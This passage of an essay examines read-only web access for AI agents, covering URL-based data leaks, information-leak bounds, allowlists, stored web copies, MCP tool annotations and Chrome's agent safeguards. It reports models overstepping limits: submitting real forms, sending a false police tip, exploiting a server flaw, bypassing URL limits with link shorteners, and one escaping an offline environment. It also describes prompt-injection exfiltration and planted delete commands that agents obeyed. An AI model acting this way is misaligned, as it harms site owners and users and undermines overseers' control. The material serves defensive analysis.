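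Willison thinks the list of allowed domains is much stronger protection, as long as nobody can use any of those domains to get data out. He adds that this is tricky to ensure, and the earlier cases show why. Vanderbilt's link shortener belongs to a respectable university, but it published its visitors' requests. DseWiki would have looked harmless on a list of programming sites.

### Non-interference

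Neither company's rule guarantees that nothing private gets out. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives an exact definition of such a guarantee, under the name non-interference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

They model a computer system as a machine that receives commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w′ be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Let V(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Then G doesn't interfere with a second group, G′, if

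V(u, w) = V(u, w′)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. In other words, nobody in G′ can ever tell whether the members of G did anything.

For an agent, let G be whoever supplies the private data, such as the people who email the user, and let G′ be the outside servers. Non-interference then requires every outside server to receive exactly the requests it would have received if the user's mailbox had been empty. OpenAI's example violates this because the request contains the user's data.

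The definition also covers changes. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of the ability to create, write, modify or delete a file. If that ability doesn't interfere with a user, none of those commands can change what the user reads from the file. This is close to the first section's test for whether a request is read-only relative to the protected state P. So "nothing changes" and "nothing gets out" have the same form, except that the first requires the agent not to interfere and the second requires this of the private data.

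SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says non-interference has served well as a basis for military security policies. But it is too strict for most personal assistants. Suppose a user asks an agent to read an email about a meeting and look up a train. The email says the meeting is in Leeds, so the agent fetches the timetable for Leeds. If the email had said York, the railway's server would have received a different request. That difference counts as interference, even though the user wanted the agent to base its search on the email.

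An agent could satisfy the definition by finishing its web research and losing web access before it opens the mailbox. This order suits some tasks, but not the one about the train. For tasks it doesn't suit, the practical question is how much information gets out, and that amount has an upper limit.

### How much the choice of an address can reveal

Even if every permitted address is public and contains nothing private, the agent's choice among them can depend on private data. Someone who sees which address the agent fetched may learn something about that data. If there are N permitted addresses, one fetch can convey at most

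log₂ N bits.

An agent's choice between two permitted addresses can reveal one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among 1,024 addresses can reveal up to ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the agent may also fetch nothing, the limit for N addresses is log₂(N + 1) bits, which is hardly different when N is large. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper on the check that some information can still leak this way.

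The limit is a worst case. An agent that nobody has misled picks addresses for ordinary reasons and usually reveals much less. N counts only addresses whose requests the observer can see. The index may contain billions of pages, but the owner of a small site sees only the requests for that site's pages. A good list of allowed domains is a strong defense because an attacker who can't see requests to any site on the list learns nothing from the agent's choice of address, however many pages those sites have.

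One fetch from a set of 1,024 addresses can convey at most 10 bits, and k fetches from a set of N can convey at most k × log₂ N bits. Suppose the secret is which of a country's 30 million homes the user lives in. Identifying one home takes about 25 bits, so three fetches from 1,024 addresses would be enough in principle. Two fetches could convey 20 bits, which would narrow the 30 million homes down to about 30.

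By this formula, ten fetches from a list of 1,024 addresses can convey up to 100 bits. Halving the number of addresses reduces this only to 90 bits, while halving the number of fetches reduces it to 50. Unless the list is very short, restricting how often an agent can fetch is therefore more effective than removing addresses.

An hourly limit on fetches only slows a leak. If an agent can make r fetches an hour, each to one of N web addresses, it can leak up to r × t × log₂ N bits in t hours. This is good enough for a secret that expires. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. If the agent can make only one fetch, from a choice of 1,024 web addresses, in the ten minutes before the code expires, an attacker is still left with almost a thousand possible codes. A home address stays the same for years, so it needs a limit on the total number of fetches, including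 those in later conversations if the agent remembers the home address.

Claude's fetch tool has a setting for the maximum number of fetches, but Anthropic applies it to each turn separately, so a ten-turn conversation can use the full limit ten times. There is no default limit, so a developer who doesn't set one gets no protection. Anthropic says failed fetches count toward the limit, which is the right choice because a request that ends in an error may already be in the server's log.

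Embrace The Red suggests caching each response for a few minutes or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either way, repeating a fetch gives the site no new information. This helps a lot if the list is short. With four permitted addresses and four fetches, the limit drops from 8 bits to about 4.6. With 1,024 addresses and ten fetches, it stays at almost 100 bits, because an agent with that many addresses has little need to repeat one.

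### Pages the agent can no longer reach

Both rules have a drawback, because an agent sometimes has a good reason to compose an address. The table shows the result of applying each rule to five addresses.

| Address | ChatGPT's check | Claude's fetch tool |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known article that the model remembers from its training | Opens it | Refuses until the user, a search or another permitted source supplies the address |
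| An address that the user typed | Opens it | Opens it |
| "See your shifts", the personal link in the garden's email | Warns the user or has the agent look elsewhere | Opens it if the email is in the user's message or came from the developer's mail program |
| A search on a website, with words the agent chose | Warns or looks elsewhere, unless the crawler has recorded the same search | Refuses, unless the same address is already in the conversation |
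| An address to which the agent has added the user's data | Warns or looks elsewhere | Refuses |

The third row shows an unintended benefit of OpenAI's check. The link to the shifts contains a token made for one volunteer, so it shouldn't be in a public index, and the agent won't accept the shifts without asking. Anthropic's rule doesn't provide this protection, because the link was in the email and Claude didn't have to compose it.

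Users lose the most in the fourth row. To search a site by GET, the agent has to put the search words in the address, and many statistics sites need the year and region there too. The check can't determine whether the words came from a public question or from the user's medical file. An agent that is also under a GET-only rule can't search by POST either, so it can hardly use a website's search box.

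Anthropic works around this by letting Claude use a separate search tool first and then fetch one of the results. That works for articles and documentation, but less well for figures that a site produces only when somebody fills in its form, since a general search engine may never have indexed the resulting page. The search terms can also contain private data, though they go to a search provider the developer knows about rather than to a server an attacker chose. The user can run the site's search and paste the resulting address into the chat, but that means doing part of the agent's work.

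The rules seem worth the nuisance of failed searches for an assistant that reads its user's mail, since a leaked home address can't be recalled. For an agent that has no private data, they protect very little privacy, and the searches they block may be most of its job. Such an agent might still need them, because a ban on composed addresses would also have stopped the edits on DseWiki. A user with more to lose can give up live access altogether, as in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits browsing to stored copies.

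## Stored copies of the web in place of live access

An agent that may fetch only certain addresses still sends requests to the live web. The strictest kind of read-only access eliminates those requests by having the agent read copies of pages that a crawler saved in advance.

Stored copies would have stopped the edits on DseWiki. An address that contains an agent's message isn't in the store, so fetching it would have produced an error instead of an edit. An address with a user's private data at the end would fail too. By the test in the first section, reading a stored copy is read-only relative to every live website, as long as the agent's lookups don't affect what the crawler fetches next. If a failed lookup made the crawler fetch the missing page, the agent could cause live requests again, including to addresses it had composed.

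Even when an agent reads a stored copy, the company that runs the store can log each lookup, and the crawler that saved the page probably already changed a log or a counter on the original site.

### One crawl, 10,000 readers

If a crawler fetches a page once and agents read the copy 10,000 times, the page's visit counter goes up by 1. It would have gone up by 10,000 if the agents had fetched the live page each time.

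On the flood page from the section on visit counters, 400 agents raised a day's count from 50 to 850. With a stored copy, the count would be 51. That is close to the number of human visits, but it can understate how many people used the page's information. If each agent was working for a different person, the town can't learn about those 400 people unless the store's operator tells it.

The crawler also has to come back if the copy is to stay current. If it returns every T days, the copy that an agent reads is on average T/2 days old. For 10,000 reads spread evenly over a year, the choice looks like this:

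| How agents get the page | Visits added in a year | Average age of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetch every time | 10,000 | None |
| Copy renewed every day | 365 | 12 hours |
| Copy renewed every week | 52 | 3.5 days |
| One copy, made on 1 January | 1 | 6 months |

Even if the stored copy is renewed daily, it removes more than 96% of the visits to this page. But this page is popular, and a crawler also copies pages that nobody will ever open. If it copies a million pages and agents read only 10,000 before the next crawl, live access would have caused a hundredth of the traffic. Bulk crawling of obscure pages strains the servers that host the Linux source code, so a store can strain such sites unless it reuses a crawl that the company makes anyway.

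### The forms Claude submitted

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took live web access away from some of their models because the models had been doing things on sites that nobody had asked them to do.

Anthropic announced on 9 October that it was restricting live internet access in all internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. The announcement came in a report on cases in which Claude had got around limits on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an earlier restriction applied only to some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The new one will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. The New Indian Express described it as a restriction on the company's newest models, which makes it sound broader than it is, because Anthropic announced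 no change to web access in its customers' products.

Several of the cases involved forms. An unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to work on, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page first.

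Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but allowed it to submit forms by not mentioning them. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police say the tip, sent on 18 July, went to spam and never reached their Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

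In other cases, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's public analysis tool to run commands on the server and finish a calculation, and Claude Mythos 5 accessed public data that normally costs money. Several models used link shorteners to get around the URL length limit in some of Anthropic's fetch tools.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. That seems right about the harm done, though a more convincing false tip could have directed detectives toward an innocent person.

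The government form is the best reason to cut off the live web as well as supply copies. A practice copy offers no protection if the agent can use the original when the copy fails to load. Without a live connection, the agent would leave the task unfinished, and the government agency would receive nothing.

Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It has built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour where live access remains, and they blocked every reported case in its own tests. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

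### OpenAI's "offline world"

OpenAI went further than Anthropic by cutting off internet access during training as well as tests. On 23 October 2026 it announced that its most advanced ("frontier") models train without internet access. They instead use an "offline world", a large store of saved and indexed pages.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents may still use browsers, computer-use tools and environments for running code, all inside a closed system, and can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI doesn't think the live internet is necessary for training or for "most evaluation".

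OpenAI based its decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It can't yet be sure that a model will behave, that its monitors will detect misbehavior, or that other people's systems will withstand it. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, the company considers live access useful for teaching web skills, but it also sees a risk that a capable model with the wrong aims could affect systems outside the company's control.

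OpenAI was already using a stored copy of the web by 20 September, before it announced the policy. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement on X that a model got out of the offline environment that day through a mistake in the settings for name lookups. The model used its access to reach another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

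In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explains that earlier that year a misconfigured test environment run by another company let Claude models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Giving an agent saved pages doesn't make it read-only if its network still lets it reach the internet.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI removed many of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. During the pause, it set teams of its own agents to look for gaps. According to Business Standard, OpenAI found that "almost every one of these services" had vulnerabilities that gave the agents limited internet access. On X, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, among other weaknesses, but added that they found no route to the internet that they could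 easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. Both accounts can be true, but the second depends on the monitors working. OpenAI has since installed software patches and tightened its network restrictions. Even removing every connection would not fully isolate the systems, because systems without a network can still share other state.

OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't described those safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to restoring access. The restriction was still in force on 18 November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It said it relies most on isolation during training, and more on a model's alignment and other controls once people start using the model. A model that learned to browse offline may therefore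 get access to the live web later, when it works for customers.

### Doubts about disconnecting

In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained on X that almost all their posts drew five to ten comments about insecure sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain the models. Many commenters asked why OpenAI didn't just disconnect the models. The engineer doubted it was that simple, replying that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But the engineer did think the problem could be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET.

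Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was more sceptical. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, he told Fortune in October that to separate its data centres from the internet, a company would more or less have to move its research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He wasn't convinced that the security benefits justified this burden for a company acting alone.

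Adler was talking about an air gap, which means no connection between the data centre and the outside. OpenAI has described barriers around its computing cluster but hasn't announced an air gap, so its announcement doesn't refute him. The flaws in the metrics and logging services support part of his case, because they show that partial separation leaves possible ways out.

He was also right that separation is expensive. OpenAI has acknowledged that stricter security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But when a company gives its agents live access to the web during training, strangers have to deal with some of its mistakes, as did the volunteer who spent hours cleaning up DseWiki. It seems fairer for OpenAI to pay for separation than to leave strangers with that work.

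### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already applied the same idea in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting it launched for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI explains that browsing in this mode uses only saved pages, so no live requests leave the network it controls.

The purpose is different from that of the offline world. In training, OpenAI wants to protect other people's systems from its models. Lockdown Mode protects the user's data from an attacker who has planted instructions in a page or a file. It costs the user quite a lot, as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page sets out:

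| Function | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads saved pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give them network access |
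| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can use files that the user uploads |
| Shopping agents and Finances | Unavailable on personal and self-serve business accounts |

The setting doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which keeps whatever network access it has. It also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or stop OpenAI from using conversations to improve its models. A user can switch the setting off for a single chat.

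Connected apps are harder to secure because they give the agent access to more than the stored copies. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes through apps where these conflict with its protections. In organisations with managed accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to permit changes through an app unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't be able to see the result. This is sensible, since an attacker can receive stolen data through a calendar entry they can read, just as they can through a web address recorded in their server's log. Reading through a trusted app is safer in this respect, but it can give the agent the private data that an attacker wants to steal.

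The setting makes it much harder for malicious instructions in a page to send anything out, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it stops prompt injection. A saved page can contain such instructions just as a live one can, and they may still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

### Stale pages, missing pages and forms that do nothing

OpenAI's help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* acknowledges drawbacks to browsing from saved pages, which organisations can use with or without the rest of Lockdown Mode. OpenAI doesn't guarantee how soon it will update its copy of any particular page, and search results may not show when it made the copy. Someone reading about the French Revolution will rarely notice, but someone checking tonight's trains may get last week's timetable with no sign that it is old. For the same reason, OpenAI advises against using offline search to prove what a page contained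 at a particular time.

Many pages are missing from the store because their sites block crawlers or require a login, or because the pages are too new or obscure for the crawler to have found. Pages that depend on scripts may be incomplete. If a page is missing, ChatGPT can't retrieve it, so the user has to upload the material, paste in the text or, if the organisation allows it, switch to live search.

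Sites that produce figures on request are the hardest to copy. Suppose a statistics site has a form with 50 regions, 20 years and 30 topics. The form can return 30,000 different results (50 × 20 × 30), and a crawler that saves only the form page captures none of them. An agent with live access can get the figure it needs with one request.

Saved forms are also poor training for an agent that will later have to fill in real ones, because there is no server behind them to reject a badly written date or ask for confirmation. OpenAI therefore uses simulated websites as well as saved pages. Somebody has to build these simulations and keep them realistic, because a model could learn bad habits from an inaccurate one. If every practice form showed a confirmation page before accepting anything, a model might learn to expect one everywhere. That expectation led Haiku 4.5 to submit a real form.

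Stored copies need more upkeep as models improve. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, sometimes in unexpected ways. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame" (roughly, reason about the test instead of just doing the task), and they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Good or bad behaviour on saved pages is therefore an uncertain guide to how an agent will behave on live ones.

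## Read-only labels in the Model Context Protocol and in Chrome

Most agents that work for customers need live pages, so somebody has to decide which of their actions count as reading. One approach is the definition by label from the first section, which means deciding in advance and attaching a label to tools, as the Model Context Protocol does, or to websites, as Google Chrome does.

### Four hints about a tool

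The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI applications use outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers who use MCP don't have to build a separate connection for every tool. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model and connects to servers, which are programs that offer tools, often written by other developers. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with a server.

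Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's current revision of 28 July 2026, uses a weather tool as an example. The client requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model selects "get_weather", the client sends the call with the input "New York", and the server returns a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy conditions. As with a website, the client can't see what the server did to produce the result.

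The server's developer can add annotations that describe a tool's effects in advance. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the format of every message, has four annotations about behaviour. Each is true or false and has a default value that applies if the developer leaves it out.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | False |
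| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | Repeating a call may have a further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works within a closed domain, as a memory tool does | True |

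The destructive and idempotent hints apply only if the tool isn't read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may change or destroy things, have further effects if called twice, and reach the outside world.

The read-only hint depends on the word "environment", which the schema doesn't define. The environment corresponds to the protected state P from the first section, so two developers with different ideas of a tool's environment can give the same tool different labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a read-only tool "has no side effects". Nearly every tool that fetches live web pages would fail this definition, because its requests are recorded in server logs.

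### Why clients shouldn't rely on the hints

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. These rules exist because whoever wrote the tool also wrote the label. In a March blog post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) points out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An honest developer can also mislabel a tool, or change it and forget to update the label.

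People raised this problem before annotations entered the specification in March 2025. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The project compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

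A partial answer to Spahr-Summers is that a host could let an untrusted developer's hints add a warning but never remove one. A malicious developer gains a lot by falsely declaring a tool read-only, since the host may then skip a confirmation, but gains little by falsely declaring it destructive, since the worst result is an unnecessary question to the user.

The rule about trusted servers is weaker than it looks, because the client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server once the user installs it. If a user installs a stranger's server just to try it out, those clients will trust all of its labels.

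### Labelling a tool that visits any page

Suppose a developer writes a tool called "visit page" whose only input is a web address. The code sends a GET request to that address, extracts the text and returns it to the model. The code doesn't write to a file or a database, so the developer labels the tool read-only and open-world.

Here is what the same code does with five addresses from earlier sections:

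| Address the model supplies | What happens |
|---|---|
| The page about the town's flood defences | The visit counter goes up by one |
| "See your shifts" in the garden's email | The user accepts the shifts |
| A DseWiki address that contains a page name and new text | The wiki saves the text |
| "attacker.example/collect?data=" and the user's email address | The attacker receives the email address |
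| An internal page's address ending in "do=delete" | The page disappears, if the site accepts the request |

The developer was right about the code, but the effect of a call depends on the address, and the developer attached the label before anyone had chosen one. A tool is read-only relative to P only if, for every input the tool accepts, the call leaves P as it would otherwise have been. The developer of a weather tool can check this, because one server handles every place name. "Visit page" accepts any address on the web, and its developer knows nothing about most of the servers behind those addresses. If P includes other people's pages, a single site like DseWiki makes the label false.

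The developer could defend the label by taking "environment" to mean the computer that runs the tool. The label would then be accurate, but a host that skips the confirmation step would be relying on it to cover much more than that computer. The developer could instead label the tool by what it can do. It isn't read-only, and it may be destructive, since a wiki edit can replace somebody's text. It isn't idempotent, since five visits can add five to a counter, and it is open-world. Those four values are the defaults, so labeling the tool accurately has the same effect as leaving it unlabeled.

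A host that honours the defaults would then ask the user before opening each article, which few users would tolerate for long. A better solution is to split the tool into two versions. One reads only saved copies of pages, so the developer can reasonably call it read-only. The other opens live addresses and keeps the cautious defaults. The project's interest group on annotations also plans to discuss whether some annotations should vary with each call. That would suit "visit page", though somebody would still have to judge each unfamiliar address before the tool fetched it.

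PolicyLayer is a company that sells software for enforcing rules on tool calls. Its *visit_page* classifies the tool of that name as "Read" with low risk, on the grounds that the tool has no side effects beyond fetching data. The company concedes that a visit "could theoretically interact with server-side logging or tracking", but web servers routinely log visits. The tool can also take screenshots, which suggests that it loads pages in a browser. If so, a page's measurement scripts and advertisements may run too.

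PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Tool Annotations?* warns that developers' annotations are self-reported and unverified. But PolicyLayer based its own classification on the tool's name and description, which the developer presumably wrote as well. PolicyLayer does list the address input as a risk signal. Its customers can require approval for each call or limit the rate, for example to ten calls a minute. PolicyLayer counts calls separately for each agent session, so at that limit the 400 agents on the flood page could still make 4,000 requests a minute in total.

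A label on one tool also doesn't cover what the tool can do in combination with others. The MCP project's post cites Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A "visit page" tool supplies the last two. If the user adds a tool that reads their mail, an attacker's page can get the agent to leak an email by visiting a web address that contains its text, even though both tools may be labeled read-only.

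### How accurate are the labels?

Many tools have no labels to check. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. They found at least one annotation on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher accounts for 45% of the tools and fills in all four annotations on each. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one annotation drops to 52.8%.

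The publisher's usual combination of labels is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It appears on 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of other publishers' tools. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so they measured what developers declare without checking whether it is true.

Annotation coverage was lower in a smaller random sample. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had no annotations.

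*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring false labels. The researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, used a program to pick out tools that might be destructive, and used language models to check the code of 366 of them. The models classified 269 as destructive. Human reviewers checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 they were sure about.

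Yao and colleagues then paired these 269 tools with 41 popular hosts and developer toolkits. They calculated how often a destructive tool would run without approval if every host asked the user before each call unless the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive. This would happen in 5.4% of the pairs, or at least 10.6% when they included destructive tools that their program had missed. Because the calculation treats all hosts alike, roughly one destructive tool in 18, and perhaps more than one in ten, has a label that would stop a host from asking.

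Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but the schema lets a developer call a tool non-destructive if it only adds things, as sending a message arguably does. The human reviewers also thought the models had classified some reversible actions as destructive. The study covers only tools that Yao and colleagues consider destructive, so it doesn't show how often read-only labels on page-fetching tools are wrong.

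For now, false labels do less damage than they could because most hosts ignore labels. Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, and a "destructive" label made no difference in 39. OpenAI's Codex CLI is the exception, since it uses annotations to decide whether to ask for approval. Microsoft's VS Code asks by default, except for tools marked read-only. Relying on labels makes these two hosts more useful to honest developers but also easier to mislead.

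A correct label doesn't help either if the host ignores it. Yao and colleagues gave agents a tool that deleted notes and was marked as dangerous only by an annotation. They then planted an instruction to delete a second note that the user hadn't mentioned. Across four toolkits and five inexpensive models, the agents tried to follow the instruction 180 times and succeeded every time.

If applications asked the user about every tool that lacks a safe label, they would prevent most of this, but they would also ask many pointless questions. For tools that looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, applications now ask in 32.5% of pairs, and that would rise to 82.6%. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, note that MCP has no standard mechanism for oversight, so each application's developers decide how much control to impose.

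A label can go out of date after somebody has checked it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. The registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so a host has nothing to compare the new ones with. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose code doesn't match their descriptions, recommends running uncertain or high-risk tools in isolation or with restricted permissions.

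### Chrome's two sets of sites

Chrome's browsing agent uses Google's Gemini model in the user's own browser, where the user may have logged in to many sites. In December 2025, Google explained how it planned to limit the agent in Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. For each session, the design keeps two sets of "origins", meaning roughly websites:

- On a read-only origin, Gemini may take in the content.
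- On a read-writable origin, Gemini may also click and type.

Suppose a user asks the agent to add the ingredients from a recipe site to a shopping cart on a grocer's site. The recipe site can be read-only, but the grocer's site has to be read-writable. An advertisement on the recipe page comes from a third site that is in neither set, so Chrome doesn't show its content to Gemini, although the user still sees it.

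A site enters a set in three steps:

1. The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses the next action, proposes a site.
2. A separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. It has no access to untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly.
3. If the gating function approves, Chrome adds the site to the set and opens the page.

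Chrome applies the same check when a page tries to redirect the browser to a new site. The planner can use pages that the user has shared with it, but it can't add a site without approval. Chrome also lets the model generate only known, public web addresses to prevent data leaks through them, much like OpenAI's check in ChatGPT.

If the recipe page contained an instruction to visit the user's bank, the gating function should block the visit because the bank is unrelated to the user's task. If the page contained an instruction to order 50 tins of caviar, the sets wouldn't prevent the order, because the agent is already allowed to click on the grocer's site. Chrome has another model for such cases, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page.

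Some actions also need the user's consent:

| Before the agent does this | How Chrome recognises the situation |
|---|---|
| Opens a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical information | A fixed list of sites |
| Signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager | The agent has to ask Chrome for the sign-in, because the model has no direct access to passwords |
| Buys or pays for something, sends a message or takes another consequential action | Automated checks, after which the agent "will try to pause" |

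The word "try" implies that the checks in the last row can miss something. The first row is unusual because it requires consent to open a page, which most read-only rules allow freely. In Chrome's case, the danger is that the agent will read the user's bank balance, even if the visit changes nothing at the bank.

Parker wrote that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could click and type on any site the gating function allowed. A later Google Cloud document on the same agent still describes the critic and the limit to relevant sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested several browsing agents early in 2026 and found that in Chrome with Gemini, a successful prompt injection could expose one site's data to another site.

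### What a read-only site still records

Chrome's label limits what the agent takes in and operates. It doesn't change what happens on the site's server when Chrome opens a page. The recipe site can still log and count the visit, and the company behind the hidden advertisement can still record showing it, because Chrome loaded it for the user.

Opening a page on a read-only site can also have effects the user would care about. If the garden's site were in the read-only set and the agent opened "See your shifts", the garden would count the shifts as accepted, even though the agent clicked nothing there. The gating function would allow this because the user had asked about the garden. The check for public addresses might stop the agent if the model generated the address itself.

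Chrome's rule is also too strict in some ways. On a read-only site, the agent can't type in a museum's search box, even though searching normally changes nothing in the collection. It also can't close a cookie notice that covers the text. To let the agent search, Chrome has to make the museum's site read-writable, and then the agent can press every other button there too. A GET-only rule also blocks harmless searches if the site sends them by POST.

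### Descriptions and permissions

| | MCP's read-only annotation | Chrome's read-only set |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the label | The tool's developer | Chrome's gating function |
| What it covers | Every call to one tool, whatever the input | One site during one session |
| Who checks it | Nobody, unless the host's developers or the user do | Chrome prevents clicks and typing, but the choice of site depends on a model's judgement |
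| If the label is too generous | A host that relies on it may run a harmful call without asking | Hostile text reaches the model, or the agent can operate a site it shouldn't |
| If the label is too cautious | The user has to approve harmless calls | The agent can't get information it needs |

Chrome's label deserves more trust than MCP's, mainly because it is a permission that limits Chrome's own agent, and Chrome can enforce that limit even if the site's owner is hostile. An MCP annotation describes what somebody else's program will do, and the description can be false. Chrome can still put the wrong site in the read-only set, but that choice lasts for one session, whereas a wrong annotation applies wherever people install the tool.

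An MCP host can enforce some tool descriptions. If a tool is described as only reading local files, the host can run it in a sandbox where it can't write files or use the network. A false label then does little harm, because any attempt to delete a file fails. The Model Context Protocol project also recommends sandboxing or network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee. But a "visit page" tool has to send requests, so a sandbox that lets it fetch the garden's agenda will also let it accept the shifts, unless the host checks each address against a policy.

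## Rules for each action, compared with read-only rules on eight requests

A host that checks each address can use far more information than a label contains. Suppose an agent has read the garden's email and is about to open "See your shifts". With Chrome's read-only set, the decision would depend on the site's name. A per-action policy can also take into account the token in the address and the fact that the user only wanted to know when a meeting starts. It then allows the request, refuses it, or asks the user.

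| Input | Example of a rule that uses it |
|---|---|
| Destination | Refuse links that lead to an advertising company |
| Method | Ask before sending a POST to an unfamiliar address |
| Content | Ask before sending a private detail, and refuse an address into which the agent has written whole sentences |
| Credentials | Send no cookies, and ask before opening a link that contains a token |
| Task | Refuse a purchase unless the user asked for one |
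| Earlier requests | Stop after 100 requests to one site in an hour |

The read-only rules in the earlier sections are policies of the same kind, but they leave out most of the inputs. A GET-only rule uses the method, a list of permitted sites uses the destination, and OpenAI's check uses the full address. A policy with all six inputs could reproduce any of these rules, so in principle it can do at least as well. It will do better in practice only if someone can write rules that use the extra information correctly.

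The check should run outside the model that controls the agent, because a page that misleads the model could otherwise mislead the check too. Some developers put it between the agent and its tools. Others put it in the browser, where it can stop an outgoing HTTP request or hide part of a page. *AC4A* (2026) gives the example of a game website where an agent with read permission sees the game history, but solid boxes cover the delete buttons.

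### Conseca and Progent

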